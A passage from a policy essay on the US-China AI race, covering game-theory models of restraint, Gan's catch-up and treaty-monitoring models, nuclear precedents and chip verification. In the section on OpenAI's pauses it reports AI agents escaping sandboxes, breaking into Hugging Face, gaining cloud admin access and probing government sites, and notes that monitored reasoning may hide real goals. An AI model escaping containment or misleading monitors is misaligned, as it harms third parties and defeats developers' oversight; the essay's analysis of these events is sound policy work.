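| Emery-Xu and colleagues | A small lead decides the race | Chance has a larger role |

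In the first three rows, the change turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Root finds only that cooperation could become possible. In the last two models, precautions vary by degree, so the change makes the race safer without turning one game into the other.

In the first three models, none of these changes makes restraint the best choice against a rival determined to race. Evidence that AI is more dangerous than governments had thought could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without stopping the race, because each government would also have to believe the other had drawn the same conclusion.

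### What the two governments appear to believe

American officials speak about losing the race in extreme terms. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled ahead of the United States on AI (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

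The same official also acknowledges a common danger. A week after that remark, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. In November, Bessent spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology," according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue Bessent described covers testing and serious incidents but includes no commitment to slow down.

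A November 2026 essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Evidence about China's actions is older. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment showed that China was racing toward AGI. They argued at the time that the United States wasn't fully racing either, since governments invested little in the most advanced models and researchers still moved between the two countries. Much may have changed since then.

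These statements are weak evidence of which game the governments are playing. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ in whether the United States would still race if it knew that China was holding back, whereas Bessent's remark in September is about how bad it would be to fall behind. Holding back while the rival races is the worst result in both games, so a government in either could have said the same thing. Taking the remark literally would not settle the matter either, because even if being second were worth nothing, the dividing line in the RAND example would rise only from 16 to 20.

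Officials also have reasons to exaggerate. An American government may stress the race because it wants support for data centers at home or wants to convince China that it can never catch up. A Chinese government that thinks it is behind may stress the danger because a pause would hurt the leader more. Publishing a warning in a party journal has almost no downside and doesn't bind anyone who decides how much to spend on AI.

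Costly actions are better evidence, but they can be ambiguous too. US controls on chip exports to China could come from a country that wants to win, or from one that would gladly hold back but doubts that China would do the same. Trump has been reluctant to add guardrails, but he made that choice without any assurance of Chinese restraint, so it is unclear what he would do if he had one.

A government's attitude to inspection might be more revealing. In a stag hunt, a country that is holding back wants its rival to know, because the rival will then hold back as well. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would like to inspect its rival while hiding its own work. So a government that offered to open its largest AI projects to inspection would give some evidence that it preferred mutual restraint to winning. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because a government that preferred mutual restraint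 might also refuse in order to protect its military secrets.

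## How far restraint can go without a treaty

Even a company or country determined to win the AI race has reason to keep its systems under control, because a system that escapes is likely to harm its developer first. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that they also compromised some of its own research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

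### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. It cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework. Smaller training runs and tests continued after the two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold.

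The second pause began after an incident on September 20, when an agent in training that was meant to see only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later halted all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on October 24.

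*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the newspaper Beijing Business Today, reports that in the second incident OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. ChatGPT kept running throughout. The article also reports that Anthropic, whose models had escaped from test environments too, moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused nonessential training.

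Both pauses look like self-enforcing restraint because OpenAI did not make either conditional on a competitor's promise, but self-interest may not fully explain them. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI announced the second pause hours after disclosing that its agents had misbehaved on federal websites.

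### Containing a system and slowing its development

A developer can contain a system by isolating it from the internet, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. Containment is expensive and slows work somewhat. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors, and says that securing its research systems caused "great cost and delays." But once the controls work, the developer can keep building more capable models with them in place.

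Slowing development delays newer models, which gives researchers more time to understand the current ones. OpenAI did slow down, but mainly to repair its containment. Its two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, not counting the run that stayed on hold.

OpenAI wants governments to require every developer to secure the systems it controls, but thinks that pacing the most advanced AI will take collective action among companies and government measures that change their incentives. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a later post in which OpenAI argued that a company holding back alone can fall behind competitors, and described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage.

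Containment is therefore the precaution a racing developer is most likely to take without an agreement, but it may not be enough. OpenAI had announced stronger network isolation only a month before the September incident, and in its safety argument for that training run it assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Monitoring has weaknesses too. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that a model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors examine, does not always reflect its real goals. Good containment might also speed up the race if it makes a developer confident enough to train a system it would otherwise have postponed.

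In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, OpenAI proposes requiring developers to document their safeguards before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. A national rule could set a stricter standard than each developer would choose for itself. It could also slow all of a country's companies equally, so that none lost ground to the others, but the country would lose ground to its rival.

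### How long a leader can stop

A country that is ahead can use part of its lead to slow down. President Trump rejected this in September, saying that the United States was not "putting on brakes" and would stay well ahead of China, Condon reports. How much a leading country can slow down without losing its lead depends on how fast the country behind it would catch up.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how far restraint can go without a treaty. The model covers a takeoff period, in which AI does more and more of the work of improving AI. The period starts with a system that can automate the engineering of AI models and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader completes it in 18 months.

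The follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds an amount *a* each month, and it learns from the leader, for example by adopting its methods. Gan calls this learning diffusion, and assumes that it closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap *G* each month. The follower's speed is therefore

*a* + δ*G*.

If the leader stops, the gap shrinks at this speed. The time the follower needs to close any small piece of the gap is the size of the piece divided by its speed at that point. Adding up all the pieces, from the initial gap down to zero, gives the catch-up time:

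*T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*).

Suppose the follower is 100 units behind and advances by 16.7 units a month, so at that speed it is six months behind. Of those 16.7 units, 13.3 come from the leader's work and 3.3 from the follower's own research. If the leader halts, the follower slows down as it gets closer because it has less left to learn from the leader. It advances by only 10 units a month when half of the gap remains, and by little more than 3.3 near the end. With δ at 0.133, the formula gives about 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead.

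Gan's full model produces a similar result, even though it assumes that computing power keeps growing and that better AI speeds up research. In this model, a follower that is six months behind and initially draws 81% of its progress from the leader needs 12 months to catch up.

Gan calculated the 81% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project rather than measuring it. The scenario has a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, and 81% is the amount of diffusion that would make them consistent. Using the simple formula, a four-month lag with the same catch-up time would imply 94% diffusion, and an eight-month lag 58%. The leader would have less time if the follower relied on it less. A follower that drew 41% of its progress from the leader would catch up in 7.6 months, and one that had as much computing power as the leader and learned nothing from it would catch up in 4.4. So a government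 that overestimated how much its rival was copying would also overestimate how long it could stop before the rival caught up.

### Slowing down without stopping

A leader can also slow to a speed *v*. The gap then moves toward (*v* − *a*)/δ, so the follower never overtakes the leader if *v* is at least *a*, the speed of the follower's own research.

In the example with a gap of 100, a leader that slows to 5 units a month stays ahead, but its lead eventually shrinks to 12.5 units. If it then had to stop, the follower would catch up in three months instead of 12. A leader that slows to 2 units a month falls behind after about 18 months. In Gan's full model, a leader that devotes only 0.86% of its computing power to research on stronger models, instead of the usual 50%, can stay in front but ends up with almost no time to respond if something goes wrong.

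The leader can also try to slow the follower down. Halving diffusion, perhaps through better protection against theft, lengthens the catch-up time in the model from 12 months to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, which might resemble the effect of chip export controls, lengthens it to 13.5 months. Gan does not model the cost or feasibility of either measure. The follower might see such measures as an attempt to keep it behind permanently, and put more effort into catching up.

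By this standard, OpenAI's pauses cost the United States very little. They lasted less than four weeks, and other American companies kept training.

### Why domestic rules can raise the global risk

Slowing down is not always safer when a rival continues to race. Gan estimates the chance of a catastrophe from either country's AI under several policies for the leader, while the follower continues at full speed and learns about safety half as fast as the leader would at full speed. The results depend heavily on what happens when one country finishes:

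| Leader's policy | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both programs run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Keep the monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Use older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Take computing power from customers and give it to safety | 57% | 99% |
| Cut research throughout and do more safety work | 41% | 86% |
| Stop for 12 months and do safety research | 29% | 94% |

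The risk ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own systems from 75% to 65%, but it raises the follower's contribution to global risk from 13 percentage points to 47. The ceiling takes effect mainly near the end of the takeoff period, when systems are most dangerous. The leader then spends a long time close to the finish while the follower approaches with equally capable but less safe systems. Having researchers use models from some months earlier causes a similar delay. Cutting research throughout the period spreads the delay more evenly, so less of it falls at the most dangerous stage.

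In the middle column, Gan assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from both programs, for example by using its system to contain the other program. Finishing quickly is therefore a safety measure. If both programs run to the end, the risk ceiling no longer raises global risk, but it doesn't lower it either, and even a year-long pause reduces that risk only from 99% to 94%. To choose a good domestic rule, a government would need to know whether finishing first could end the danger, and nobody knows that.

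All these percentages come from illustrative inputs, including the 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk for a leader racing at full speed. The model is more useful for showing when a delay might backfire than for estimating how dangerous the race is.

Of the policies in the table, giving customers' computing power to safety research is the least risky for the leader, because it does not slow its research and so does not use up the lead. It might cost a company a lot of revenue, but a government could require it without fearing that the follower would overtake.

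### Restraint that depends on the rival's restraint

In Gan's comparison of policies, the follower races whatever the leader does, though a real rival might slow down if it expected to benefit. In the one-shot RAND model, neither country slows down when the gain from accelerating outweighs the shared danger. Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the countries choose their pace repeatedly.

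In each round, AGI arrives with probability 1 − *p*. If it does, the game ends and the countries receive the same payoffs as in the one-shot model. If it doesn't, each receives an interim return, such as profits from the AI it already has, and they play another round. The interim return is *C* for each country if both keep to the baseline pace, *D* if both accelerate, and *F* for a country that accelerates alone.

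As in the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma, each country threatens to race for good once the other does, which game theorists call a grim trigger. A country does better by keeping to the baseline if

*c* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*).

The left side is what a cheater gives up. Racing brings the shared cost *c*, and the cheater also loses the difference between *C* and *D* in each round until AGI arrives, an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) rounds. The right side is what the cheater gains immediately, through a better chance of coming first if AGI arrives in the round when it cheats and a higher interim return if it doesn't.

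In the table, *c* is 10, second place (*B*) is worth 20, and a country at the baseline pace has a 30% chance of beating one that accelerates. The interim returns are invented values of 3 for *C*, 2 for *D* and 4 for *F*. A single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Bold type marks the better choice.

| Chance that AGI arrives in each round | First place worth 100: hold back | First place worth 100: cheat | First place worth 300: hold back | First place worth 300: cheat |
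|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **87** | 71 | **187** | 175 |
| 50% | **63** | 61 | 163 | **181** |
| 80% | 61 | **64** | 161 | **196** |

While AGI seems far away, the threat of a lasting race keeps both countries at the slower pace. That threat becomes too weak as AGI gets closer, and this happens sooner when first place is worth more. Punishment also deters less when the prize is decisive, because it comes in later rounds and a country that wins in the round in which it cheats never faces it.

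Abraham and colleagues keep *p* constant, which probably makes cooperation look easier than it is. If both governments could see that AGI would arrive in a particular year, they would be back in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma that year. Each would expect the other to race that year regardless of what had happened before, so neither would have a reason to hold back the year before or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier year. This does not happen if *c* is large enough to make the final round a stag hunt, because both governments can then hold back even in that round.

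The result also depends on the interim returns. The table assumes that these are higher when both countries hold back, perhaps because they waste less money competing. But faster AI development might bring more economic growth. If *C* were 2 and *D* were 3, and AGI had only a 5% chance of arriving in each round, each country would get 107 if both raced and 98 if both held back. Neither would want an agreement, at least until AGI seemed closer.

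The length of a round can represent the time a country takes to notice that its rival has accelerated and respond. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within a year, it has only about a 6% chance of arriving within a month. With first place worth 300, countries would cheat if they needed a year to respond but hold back if they could respond within a month, even with the interim returns scaled down to monthly amounts. Quick detection therefore partly substitutes for a treaty.

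### Two nuclear precedents

The United States and the Soviet Union tried reciprocal restraint without a treaty more than once. One attempt collapsed after almost three years, and in another the two sides did most of what they had promised.

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban in Geneva. No treaty required them to stop. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his country would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

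The Soviet government announced on August 30, 1961, that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded a bomb two days later. Dozens more followed that autumn, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons. The Soviet Union had clearly prepared the series in advance. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not begin a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962. In March 1962, President Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

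On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles, about 2,000 weapons. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for its answer. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin extended them for Russia in January 1992.

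By the middle of 1992 the United States had brought the weapons home, and Russia had collected the short-range weapons stationed in the other former Soviet republics. Neither side could inspect the other's work. American officials later doubted that Russia had destroyed everything it had promised to, and Russia still has a large stock of short-range nuclear weapons.

Visibility helps explain both results. In 1961 the United States could easily detect a large explosion in the atmosphere but not the months of preparation before it, so it had no clear evidence of a breach until the Soviet Union was ready to test. In 1991 other governments could see at least some of the withdrawals because the weapons left their territory. They could not see Russia dismantling warheads, and that part of the bargain remains in doubt.

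The 1991 measures also consisted of many small steps. Each side could withdraw one type of weapon and watch what the other did before deciding on the next. The moratorium could not be carried out in steps, because a country was either testing or not, and one test was enough to end the arrangement.

Perhaps the most important factor was how much a country stood to lose if its rival cheated. Both countries kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons in 1991, so a hidden stock of artillery shells would not have changed the balance between them. But a country that kept to the moratorium while its rival prepared in secret could fall months behind in weapons design.

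But the Soviet Union also resumed testing during the Berlin crisis, whereas the withdrawals came as the Cold War was ending. Both governments had their own reasons for the withdrawals, too. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, neither wanted thousands of small nuclear weapons scattered across a country that was falling apart, and the Warsaw Pact armies that many American weapons were meant to stop no longer existed. The withdrawals were partly a harmony game, so they are weaker evidence of what reciprocity can achieve between governments that would each prefer to gain an advantage.

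A long halt in AI training would be fragile for the same reasons the test moratorium was. Researchers could keep improving their methods and engineers could keep installing chips, so a country could prepare to restart without visibly breaking its word. Smaller steps would be easier to reverse. In the earlier example of a follower six months behind, a leader that stops for one month, finds that its rival has not stopped, and then resumes still has about 84% of its lead. Governments could begin with steps of that size, or with measures such as publishing safety test results, where a cheating rival gains almost nothing. But steps small enough to risk without a treaty may also be too small to reduce the danger much.

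### Making restraint believable

A rival that sees the leader being careful may still keep racing because it fears what the winner would do. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reduce that fear. They use "restraint" to mean a decision not to threaten another country's survival, even with AI that would make this easy. A country could show restraint in this sense and still develop AI as fast as possible.

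Their main concern is that China or another nuclear power might attack the United States to stop it from gaining such an advantage. They add in a footnote that the same fear could make other governments develop AI more recklessly. A government that believed it would be safe in second place would also have less to gain from coming first, which makes racing less attractive in the RAND model.

Patell and Guest distinguish two ways to make the promise credible. **Costly signals** involve expenses or penalties that an aggressive country would be less willing to accept. For instance, a government can "tie its hands" by publicly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that it would lose its reputation if it broke its word. **Foreclosure guarantees** are actions that make it difficult or impossible for the country to carry out the threat.

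AI could weaken costly signals by greatly changing the balance of power. A damaged reputation matters to a country that needs allies and trading partners, but perhaps not to one that can dominate everyone else. An aggressive government could behave well until it had the advantage and then break its promise. The grim trigger has the same weakness, because it fails once a cheater no longer has to fear the later rounds. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.

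Intentions can also change. A new president may not share the old one's aims, and the same president may become more ambitious once domination looks possible. So even a sincere promise is limited evidence of what the country would do with much greater power.

However, the promise can be useful without being fully believable. Suppose Chinese officials see a 50% chance that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 40% chance that it would then use it to destroy their state. The combined risk is 10%. If American measures cut the last figure to 20%, the risk falls to 5%, which might be low enough to make an attack or a reckless race look worse than waiting. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible when adversaries are uncertain. The reassurance may also need to last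 only until the other country catches up.

Patell and Guest's proposals range from diplomacy to changes in the AI systems themselves. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for their models' behavior, and hardware could prevent systems from having certain capabilities. The US government could change its rules for using powerful AI internally, or the powers that govern decisions about war. Patell and Guest consider some further ideas speculative because the necessary technology does not exist yet.

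They present these as options to weigh against others, and concede that it would be hard to reassure a rival that was certain the United States was about to gain such power. Guarantees built into AI systems seem better suited to that situation than public promises, because they would still constrain a government that changed its mind. But a rival that couldn't inspect the systems or the hardware would have to take the government's word that the guarantees were real and that nobody could secretly remove them.

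## What a binding agreement on AI development must contain

A treaty between the United States and China can give each side evidence that the other is restraining its AI development, and it can penalize cheating. How much evidence and how strong a penalty the treaty needs depend on what each country stands to gain or lose from restraint, given what the other does.

In the RAND model's stag hunt, where the shared harm from racing (c) is 30, a country holds back only if it is at least 53% confident that its rival will too. If each country starts at 40% confidence, inspections that raise this to 60% can end the race. The treaty needs no penalties, because neither country wants to race if the other holds back.

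When c is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections alone don't deter racing. Even a country certain of its rival's restraint gets 66 by racing and 60 by holding back. The expected penalty for cheating must exceed this gain of 6, so if inspectors catch half of all cheaters, the penalty itself must exceed 12. Restraint is then the best reply to restraint, as in a stag hunt, but each country still needs assurance that the other will hold back, because racing remains the best reply to racing.

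Since it is unclear which game the two governments are in, a treaty with inspections but no penalties would be a gamble.

### The Montreal Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention

An agreement can penalize countries by restricting their trade. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country benefits from the ozone layer no matter who protects it, so each had some reason to let the others pay. The protocol's members agreed to stop trading these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and to stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators, from those countries.

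The economist Scott Barrett considers these trade measures central to the protocol's success. A country that stays out loses little while membership is small, but once most of its trading partners have joined, staying out costs more than giving up the chemicals. Each new member therefore gives the remaining countries more reason to join, and members rarely have to apply the measures. Nearly every country joined the protocol. Gan cites Barrett's broader argument that environmental treaties work when their terms make it worthwhile both to join and to comply.

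The Montreal Protocol had an easier task than an AI treaty would. Rich members helped poorer ones pay for substitutes, and US government estimates suggested that the United States would benefit from the cuts even if it made them alone. No country could dominate the others by secretly making refrigerants.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty with a similar threat. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. That could persuade third countries, most of which import their chips. It would have less effect on China, because the United States already restricts chip exports there.

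The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's role only in 1992.

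The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, so the treaty required little change from it. The treaty also failed to stop the Soviet Union, which wanted the weapons, and gave little assurance that other parties were complying. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet program, later said he had believed the Americans were hiding a program of their own.

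### How much monitoring deters a cheater

In Gan's agreement game, two countries can agree to pause development of more capable AI while continuing safety research, but either can secretly break the pause. The game assigns a cost to inspections, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacked.

The payoffs come from invented values. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two split evenly unless only one advances. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

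- If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = **2.5**.
- If one advances and the other never responds, the cheater gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = **3.2**.
- The country that keeps waiting meanwhile gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = **0.6**.
- If both race, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = **1.0**.

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring may let a country discover its rival's secret program in time to restart its own. Both countries are then back in the race with a payoff of 1.0 each, which is the only penalty for cheating.

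That threat deters a cheater only if the other country would carry it out. Here it would, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But if a race carried a 60% risk of catastrophe instead of 40%, racing would be worth 0.4, and a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to stay paused. The game would then be Chicken, and no amount of monitoring would deter the rival, because it would know the threat was empty.

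This problem arises in Gan's game when it uses the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which an immediate race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race more survivable. At the baseline cost of monitoring, cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A more dangerous race can therefore make an agreement harder to enforce, even though both countries want it more.

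With the original payoffs, suppose monitoring catches a cheater in time with probability *q*. The cheater's expected payoff is 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*), compared with 2.5 for complying. The two are equal when *q* is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, so deterrence doesn't require near-certain detection.

The discovery has to come within the response window. If monitoring uncovers a secret program at an average rate of *m* times a month and the window lasts *w* months, then

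*q* = 1 − e^(−*mw*).

This reaches 32% when *mw* is 0.383. With a 12-month window, *m* has to be about 0.032, so a discovery takes 31 months on average.

Each country pays 27*m* for the monitoring. It will accept this only if the cost is no more than 1.5, the difference between mutual restraint and mutual racing. Cooperation is therefore possible only if

0.383/*w* ≤ 1.5/27,

or when the response window is at least 6.9 months.

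With the least monitoring that deters cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of getting away with it. This is harmless if both governments value the outcomes as the model assumes, because neither gains by cheating. But a government that wanted victory more than its rival realized might still try. Lowering its chance of success to 10% over a 12-month window would take six times as much monitoring. That would reduce each country's payoff by 5.2, about twice the total value of cooperation.

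Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium after the two countries sign. If monitoring catches 40% of cheaters in time, one country's payoffs before the cost of monitoring are:

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| It complies | **2.5** | 0.76 |
| It cheats | 2.32 | **1.0** |

The bold figures mark a country's best replies to its rival. The treaty has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which a country should comply only if it is at least 57% confident that its rival will. If the two governments paid only for the minimum monitoring that deters cheating, with detection at 32%, each would have to be certain that the other would comply.

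### Why the response window shrinks

Countries can keep installing chips during a pause in AI development. In Gan's catch-up model, a follower that starts a secret program when the pause begins needs 12 months to reach the halted leader. Computing power doubles every six months, so a secret program that starts later has more chips and needs less time to catch up, even though the visible gap between the two countries has stayed the same.

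| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation can be sustained only until month 18.9, when the window reaches the critical 6.9 months. By month 24, the countries could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would leave each with a payoff below the 1.0 it gets from racing.

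If monitoring costs half as much, a window of about 3.4 months is enough, and cooperation can be sustained until month 31.8. The game cannot cover later dates because Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and a secret program begun after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. Doubling the original cost rules out cooperation from the start. Slow reactions also shorten the period of cooperation. If a country takes two months to restart its program, the limit moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

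These dates depend on the game's invented payoffs and on the assumption that the moment when the follower overtakes the paused leader is decisive. In Gan's simulation, however, a follower that cheats from the first day still loses the race, because the leader restarts on schedule and finishes first, in month 39.6. If only the finish mattered, that follower would gain little by cheating. The game is more realistic if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to launch a military attack.

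Whatever the exact dates, if computing power grows during a pause, inspections that were good enough in the first month may be too slow two years later. Negotiators could set a detection standard that becomes stricter over time, schedule an earlier end to the pause, or limit new chips. Gan doesn't model a limit on chips, but faster growth would make cooperation supportable for much less time. If computing power doubled every three months, cooperation would be supportable only until month 10.9.

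An agreement can also require both countries to do equal amounts of safety research. In Gan's example, this makes cooperation safer and raises its value from 2.5 to 2.6. That small change extends the limit to month 25.5, because cheating becomes less tempting and each country will pay more for monitoring.

Countries with more similar AI industries have less time to respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up. That would be too short a window for an agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring, but long enough at half that cost. A treaty could therefore depend on cheap monitoring if China's AI industry drew level with America's.

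### What inspectors could check

Nuclear inspections offer a starting point. As *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains, governments that have renounced nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and international inspectors check the declarations on site. For AI, the closest equivalent to nuclear material is the specialized chip. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced AI requires it. But inspectors need to know how the chips are used as well as where they are, since the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

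| What inspectors check | What they learn | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much computing power a country has | Possible now, though some chips may stay hidden |
| Data centers | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Possible now, if governments grant access |
| Training records | What the chips are doing | Drafts and early tools |
| Hardware guarantees | Whether a chip has followed agreed rules | Existing parts, but no design that rivals trust |

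New chips are the easiest to track because only a few companies design and manufacture them, while older ones are harder to find. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, which estimates that customer records and the size of data centers would let governments locate 98.5% of existing chips. Scher and colleagues would add intelligence gathering, data on electricity use and rewards for whistleblowers, such as asylum. Their draft requires any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility.

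*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that physical inspections to confirm where chips are could begin immediately. Checking their location remotely would require mechanisms built into the chips. Counting chips in a building is much easier than finding out what they compute.

That second task matters because most proposed rules concern training. The MIRI draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 operations and requires monitoring above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train, so the ban would cover even models that are already old. Inspectors could check a developer's records by tapping the network between chips, storing samples of the traffic and rerunning some of the work to see whether it matches the declared training.

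The verification tools are immature. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is a working draft that includes a request for engineers and policy experts to point out mistakes. Amodo, which is building such tools, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it still needs governments and companies to decide which claims about a model matter most.

Even perfect records of large training runs would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. After three years, a developer could match a run at today's limit with one twenty-seventh of the computing power. They would therefore ban research that makes AI more efficient and check the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking their jobs and placing auditors in some organizations. They estimate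 that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to follow many of them. But checking the research ban seems the weakest part of their verification plan, because they concede that a small team working on a different approach with ordinary computers could escape notice.

Hardware guarantees would put a separate processor beside the AI chip to report on its work or block forbidden uses. Each country would worry that its rival had built in a hidden flaw. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests using two such processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device whenever their outputs disagree. Inspectors would also take apart finished devices chosen at random. If they tested one in every 1,000 devices, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one if 1,000 were compromised, but only about a 10%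 chance if 100 were. Random inspection is therefore better at preventing large secret programs than at stopping someone who needs only one compromised device to steal a model.

Estimates of how soon this could work differ widely. Astral Codex Ten expects monitoring equipment to take one or two years; its writer contributed to the proposal and has recommended grants to groups building the technology. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Yet the proposal allows only about three years to get from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement. Harack's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that research now can lower the cost of later agreements and ease security concerns. In Gan's game, halving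 the cost of monitoring adds more than a year to the time that cooperation can last, which is a reason to hurry.

### Monitoring separate programs or pooling them

An agreement can let each country keep its own AI program and only monitor it, or it can pool development in a joint project. One way to compare the two is by the position a country would start from if it broke the agreement.

With monitoring alone, a follower that cheats has to close the existing gap before it can pull ahead, which gives the leader time to respond. The follower has no such protection if the leader cheats, because the leader is already ahead.

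In a joint project, both countries know the best methods and may have copies of the best models. A country that cheats therefore starts level with its rival and pulls ahead almost at once. The other country's response window lasts until that lead becomes decisive. Gan calculates that, between equal rivals, an agreement can never start if six months of full-speed progress is a decisive lead. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of progress, cooperation can be sustained until month 12.4.

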